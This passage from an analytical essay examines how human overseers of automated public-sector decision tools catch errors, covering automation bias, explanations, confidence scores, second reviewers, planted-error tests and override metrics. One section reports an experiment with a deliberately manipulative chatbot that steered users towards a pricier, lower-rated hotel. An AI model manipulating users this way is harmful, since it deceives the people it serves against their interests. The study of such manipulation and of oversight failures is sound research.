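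These conditions suit decisions that require little discretion, such as calculating a benefit from verified wages, and Green himself would let a trustworthy algorithm make most of those. Accusations of fraud are unsuitable because they can damage a person before any appeal begins. An agency could also let the system approve straightforward claims and have officials decide on every refusal.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

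Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could establish. They could insert known errors into an office's cases to see how many its officials catch, or telephone people who did not appeal and ask why. Green himself says that how much oversight could improve with better training and design is an open empirical question. It would be much harder to test whether agencies would abandon faulty tools if they could no longer point to an overseer.

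Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the figures. Suppose an automated procedure makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a procedure in which an official hears every claimant makes 60. Someone who cares most about correct results will choose the automated procedure, while someone who thinks the state owes people a hearing may accept ten more errors to provide one. Green's objection to police facial recognition also rests partly on values, because he would ban it even if it were accurate.

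Deciding where to place the burden of proof involves both facts and values. Green would presume that oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise, which protects people from untested systems. Someone more worried about prejudiced officials could ask for equally strong evidence before an agency rejects an algorithm. Until that evidence exists, the two approaches would expose different people to the risk of a wrong decision.

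## Measures that help overseers catch errors

The way an agency trains officials, designs their screens and divides the work can make human oversight better or worse. Researchers have tested several of the usual measures, mostly on doctors, students or paid online participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies of AI explanations that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, perhaps because many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the advice carefully. An agency should therefore test a measure on its own officials before relying on it.

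### Training and warnings

The EDPS recommends training that lets officials experience a tool's mistakes, rather than just telling them that tools make mistakes. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. A fraud office could show its staff 20 old flags, some of them false alarms caused by back pay, and let them find out which wrong ones they would have accepted.

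Professional experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, so it is no substitute for such training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

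Warnings cost less than courses and can make people less likely to follow manipulative advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested them on 150 people talking to a manipulative chatbot, which steered them, for example, towards a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. People without any help followed 71.7 per cent of the chatbot's recommendations. Those who saw a short, dismissible warning at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7 per cent. Those who were briefed beforehand followed about 60 per cent, but the difference between them and people without help could be due to chance.

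The warning changed people's behavior without making them measurably more aware of the manipulation. Across all groups, four in five participants never flagged any manipulative message. This adds to the doubts about the AI Act's emphasis on awareness. An agency that surveyed its officials' awareness after a course could overlook an effective measure or keep an ineffective one.

A benefits office cannot copy this warning directly, because it came from a second program that checked for manipulation. A fraud tool that could detect its own wrong flags would not raise them. The supplier can still warn officials about known weaknesses, for example that most recent flags on people with irregular incomes were wrong. Such a warning should appear only on the files it applies to, since officials will probably stop reading one that appears on every file.

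### Explanations of the output

An explanation can make an error easier to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. According to the EDPS, the study found that people valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and money was at stake. Spatola adds that people may still defer to the AI if an explanation takes too long to verify.

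Other experiments found that faulty AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with an explanation. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, reports a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations did not fully correct the effect.

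These results are compatible if explanations help only when they give people something to check. An official who reads "The employer reported €3,000 in March that the claimant did not declare" can check the payslip, and may find that the money was back pay. "This income pattern resembles earlier fraud cases" is just as easy to read, but it gives her nothing to look up and may reassure her. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

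A supplier may have to use a simpler model to produce explanations of the first kind, and might lose some accuracy. The EDPS points out that many scholars would accept that loss for decisions with serious consequences and prefer models people can understand.

### Displayed uncertainty

A tool can also estimate how likely each output is to be correct. Suppose it raises 100 flags and rates 40 of them as 60 per cent likely to be correct and the rest as 10 per cent likely. If those estimates are accurate, about 24 flags in the first group and 6 in the second are correct. An official with little time could concentrate on the first group and release most of the second after a quick check.

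The disadvantage is that the official may now look with more suspicion at the files of the 16 honest people in the first group. The percentages can also be wrong. A tool that misclassifies back pay as undeclared income may give that flag as high a percentage as a correct one, because the error is in how it processes the data. The EDPS itself warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits.

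It still recommends showing confidence scores, as a possible response to the problem demonstrated in the mammogram experiment, although that experiment did not test them. Before using the scores, an office should compare the stated percentages with the results of completed investigations, separately for groups such as self-employed people.

### A first judgement without the advice

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept the advice, for example by making them wait or decide for themselves first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an early test with 199 participants. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. However, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems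 During Decision-Making*, the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice.

More recent results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog*, people who had to write a reply to the warning followed 63 per cent of the chatbot's recommendations. This rate did not differ significantly from the rates for people who had no help or only the warning. The paper also cites a 2026 study of mental health emergencies in which cognitive forcing failed to counteract a biased AI.

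The design of a cognitive forcing function seems to affect how much people over-rely on AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* found the least over-reliance with a design called "Assumptions" and the most with one called "WhatIf". The effect was small, and no other pair of designs differed significantly. A supplier's claim that its product contains "cognitive forcing" is therefore weak evidence that officials will catch errors.

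Recording people's first judgements lets an agency see when they change them for the worse and ask why. It does not prevent such changes, which some of the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed their own mammogram readings with AI. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI showed them, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A fraud office could ask officials who change their minds which document persuaded them.

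Officials usually open a file only when the fraud tool has flagged it, so they already know the tool's result. To get an independent judgement, the office has to mix flagged and unflagged claims and hide which is which. If it has 300 flags a week and each file takes 20 minutes, adding 300 unflagged claims doubles the work from 100 to 200 hours. Mixing just 30 of the flagged claims with 30 unflagged ones adds only 10 hours, and the unflagged files may also reveal fraud that the tool missed.

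### Limits on caseload

The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions.

The evidence for a caseload limit is mostly indirect. Patent examiners searched less when short of time, but they had no AI to defer to. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts adopt the AI's wrong answers more often. A limit may therefore make officials more careful but no less likely to defer to the tool.

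Giving caseworkers half an hour for each flag is also expensive. A caseworker who clears 60 flags in an eight-hour day would clear only 16, so the office would need almost four times as many caseworkers. It could instead raise the threshold for a flag, but it would then miss more fraud. Before choosing, the office could give one group of caseworkers the lower caseload for a month, keep another group on the old one, and give both the same test files. If the first group doesn't catch more errors than the second, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

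### A second reviewer

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match in remote biometric identification, and the EDPS recommends an independent second reviewer for other decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. If each of two police officers misses 30 per cent of false facial-recognition matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent of false matches will get past both (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

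But both officers may be relying on the same high score or the same blurred photograph. If each misses a share *m* of the false matches and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If *m* is 30 per cent, the result is 9 per cent when *r* is 0, 19.5 per cent when *r* is 0.5, and 30 per cent when *r* is 1. In the last case, the police pay two people who together catch no more errors than one would.

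The way a review is organised affects how likely two reviewers are to make the same error. The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work one after the other and those who judge in parallel without knowing each other's answer. Working in sequence gives the second reviewer time to reflect on the first one's reasoning, but the second reviewer also starts from the first one's conclusion. Parallel review removes that influence, but a score that both reviewers can see may still sway them. Police using facial recognition could hide the score from one officer and ask her to compare the suspect's photograph with several similar faces, without telling her which one the system chose.

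A second reviewer also increases the number of correct results that are wrongly rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the correct matches, and one rejection is enough, the police lose up to 19 per cent of them when the officers' mistakes are independent. That loss may be acceptable to avoid a wrongful arrest. In a benefits office, where a claimant is paid if a flag is rejected, a second reviewer leads to more missed fraud and about twice the reviewing time.

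### Testing overseers with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether officials catch errors is to deliberately insert errors into the material they review. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons or other threats to X-ray images of luggage and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they noticed them. Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests a similar "forced error mode" in its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). In one of its examples, a system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and give the right range.

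To test whether officials catch wrong flags, a benefits office could take old cases that investigators have settled, change the names and attach wrong flags to 50 honest claims. It should mix these with correctly flagged claims, so that nobody can pass by rejecting every flag. The planted errors should also resemble the tool's real ones, because officials who notice an obvious error, such as a claimant born in 1850, may still miss a subtler one, such as an honest claim flagged because of back pay.

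If the officials catch 40 of the 50 wrong flags, their detection rate is 80 per cent, but because the test is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. The office therefore cannot rule out that its officials miss a third of wrong flags. If they caught 160 out of 200, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to about 74 to 85 per cent.

These intervals are based on the assumption that the answers are independent. If one official reviewed all 50 files, the result applies to her, not to the office as a whole. If five officials reviewed ten each, the results give some indication of the office's average but are too few to rank the officials, since the difference between seven and nine correct answers could easily be due to chance.

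The same test can show whether a second reviewer is worth having. If two officials each miss 15 of the 50 wrong flags and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same four or five flags on average. If they both miss the same 13, the second official has caught only two that the first one missed.

AESIA wants the forced error mode used only in test environments, because in normal operation it could cause a real error. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as they do not affect anyone or impair the operators' work. Officials who know they are being tested in a test environment will probably be more careful than usual, so the results show their best performance. A fictional claimant in the normal queue gives a more realistic picture, but the office has to stop any letter or payment order from going out, and somebody has to answer if the official telephones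 the claimant. A hundred test files at 20 minutes each also take about 33 hours of work, while real claimants wait.

Spatola urges agencies to test whether people can detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. An official who catches nearly every error in the first week may do much worse after six months of correct outputs. A test before launch, the first use AESIA proposes, cannot detect such a decline, so the office should repeat the test once the system is in use.

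### What to record beside the override rate

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, and says this raises questions about how independent their judgement was. Answering such questions requires knowing the system's error rate as well as the agreement rate.

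*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, records how often people followed or overrode the AI when it was right, and how often they did each when it was wrong. Together, these four counts resolve the ambiguity. The table shows them for two invented offices, each with 1,000 outputs and an override rate of 5 per cent.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right output | 935 | 770 |
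| Overrode a wrong output | 45 | 20 |
| Followed a wrong output | 15 | 180 |
| Overrode a right output | 5 | 30 |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 75% | 10% |

A high override rate would be equally weak evidence that overseers catch errors, since Office B could double its overrides by rejecting more correct outputs. For the same reason, managers should not set a target for overrides. The EDPS checklist includes override frequency among its performance indicators, but it also lists the error detection rate, which is more useful.

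To fill in such a table, the office needs someone to re-examine a random sample of cases, including those where the official agreed with the tool. The EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example sampling rate. AESIA advises recording what the system proposed and what the person finally did. It would also help to record the official's reason, the time spent on the file, any first judgement, whether a manager had to approve the decision, and what the re-examination found.

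### The freedom to disagree

Officials may catch an error and still leave it uncorrected if their organisation discourages disagreement. The job centre clerks in Poland had the formal power to change the system's profiles but rarely did. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Better explanations would have made little difference in those offices.

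A 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, shows how strong an employer's influence can be. According to the EDPS, it involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received advice from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests openly. An agency that rewards staff for stopping payments should expect a similar tendency, whatever its oversight policy requires.

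Some organisations may unintentionally discourage disagreement by making officials justify departing from a system's advice but not following it. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, encountered this concern in their study of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies legal rules that people have turned into software. The city stresses in its public register that the caseworker makes the final decision.

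The researchers worked with four people from the city administration, two from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. None of the eight was a caseworker. The researchers found that the city's own assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights did not track error metrics and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". They found no evidence of rights violations in the document, and the supplier may have tested the tool more thoroughly than the document shows.

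A legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The adviser feared that caseworkers might be short of time, have to write a report whenever they disagreed with Avola, and have quality assurance staff checking whether the disagreement was justified. The researchers did not observe these pressures themselves. They also constructed a hypothetical scenario in which the city's data are out of date, a caseworker trusts the tool too much and someone wrongly loses their benefits. The study therefore shows that the city's assessment could not demonstrate that anyone catches Avola's errors, but it does not show that caseworkers miss them.

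The fear is still reasonable, because requiring officials to justify only their overrides can quickly take up a lot of their time. Suppose an official reviews 16 flags a day, 12 of them wrong, and each override requires a report that takes 15 minutes to write. Rejecting all 12 would take three hours of writing, while accepting them would take none.

Abolishing the reports would make prejudiced overrides harder to expose, because written reasons help to reveal them. A fairer rule would require officials to write one sentence whether they agree with the AI or override it, naming the document on which they based their decision. This probably won't make officials think much harder, given how little the compulsory reply achieved in *AI Watchdog*. But agreeing and disagreeing would take the same effort, and auditors could check both.

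### The Spanish and European advice

AESIA's guide is not binding, and the agency plans to update it now that the Digital Omnibus has changed the AI Act. The guide's best ideas are the forced error mode and the advice to assess what people have learned from training. Both provide evidence of what officials can do, unlike course attendance records.

The AESIA guide's advice on the human in the loop is less convincing. It generally recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. But it sets no caseload limit, so an agency could follow this advice and still give a caseworker only eight minutes per file. The guide also places final responsibility for decisions on the people who interact with the system. The EDPS instead wants failures to lead to a review of the whole system rather than scapegoating, which fits better with the evidence that workload,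 managers and screen design all affect what officials do.

The EDPS also covers other measures, including caseload limits, second reviewers and the right to halt a system without reprisals. In its 2025 paper, it insists that empirical evidence must drive the design of oversight. Yet its checklist gives every measure a box to tick, whether or not experiments support it, so an agency could tick most of the boxes without knowing whether its officials catch more errors. One item could do harm by providing for escalation, if necessary to senior management, when a person disagrees with a system's high-confidence output. If officials have to defend only their disagreements in this way, they may accept the wrong outputs that look most certain.

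The EDPS checklist and AESIA's planted errors are more useful together. An office could choose a measure from the checklist, such as a second reviewer who cannot see the score, and use the planted errors to compare detection rates with and without it. If detection rises from 60 to 62 per cent while the work doubles, the office should try a different measure.
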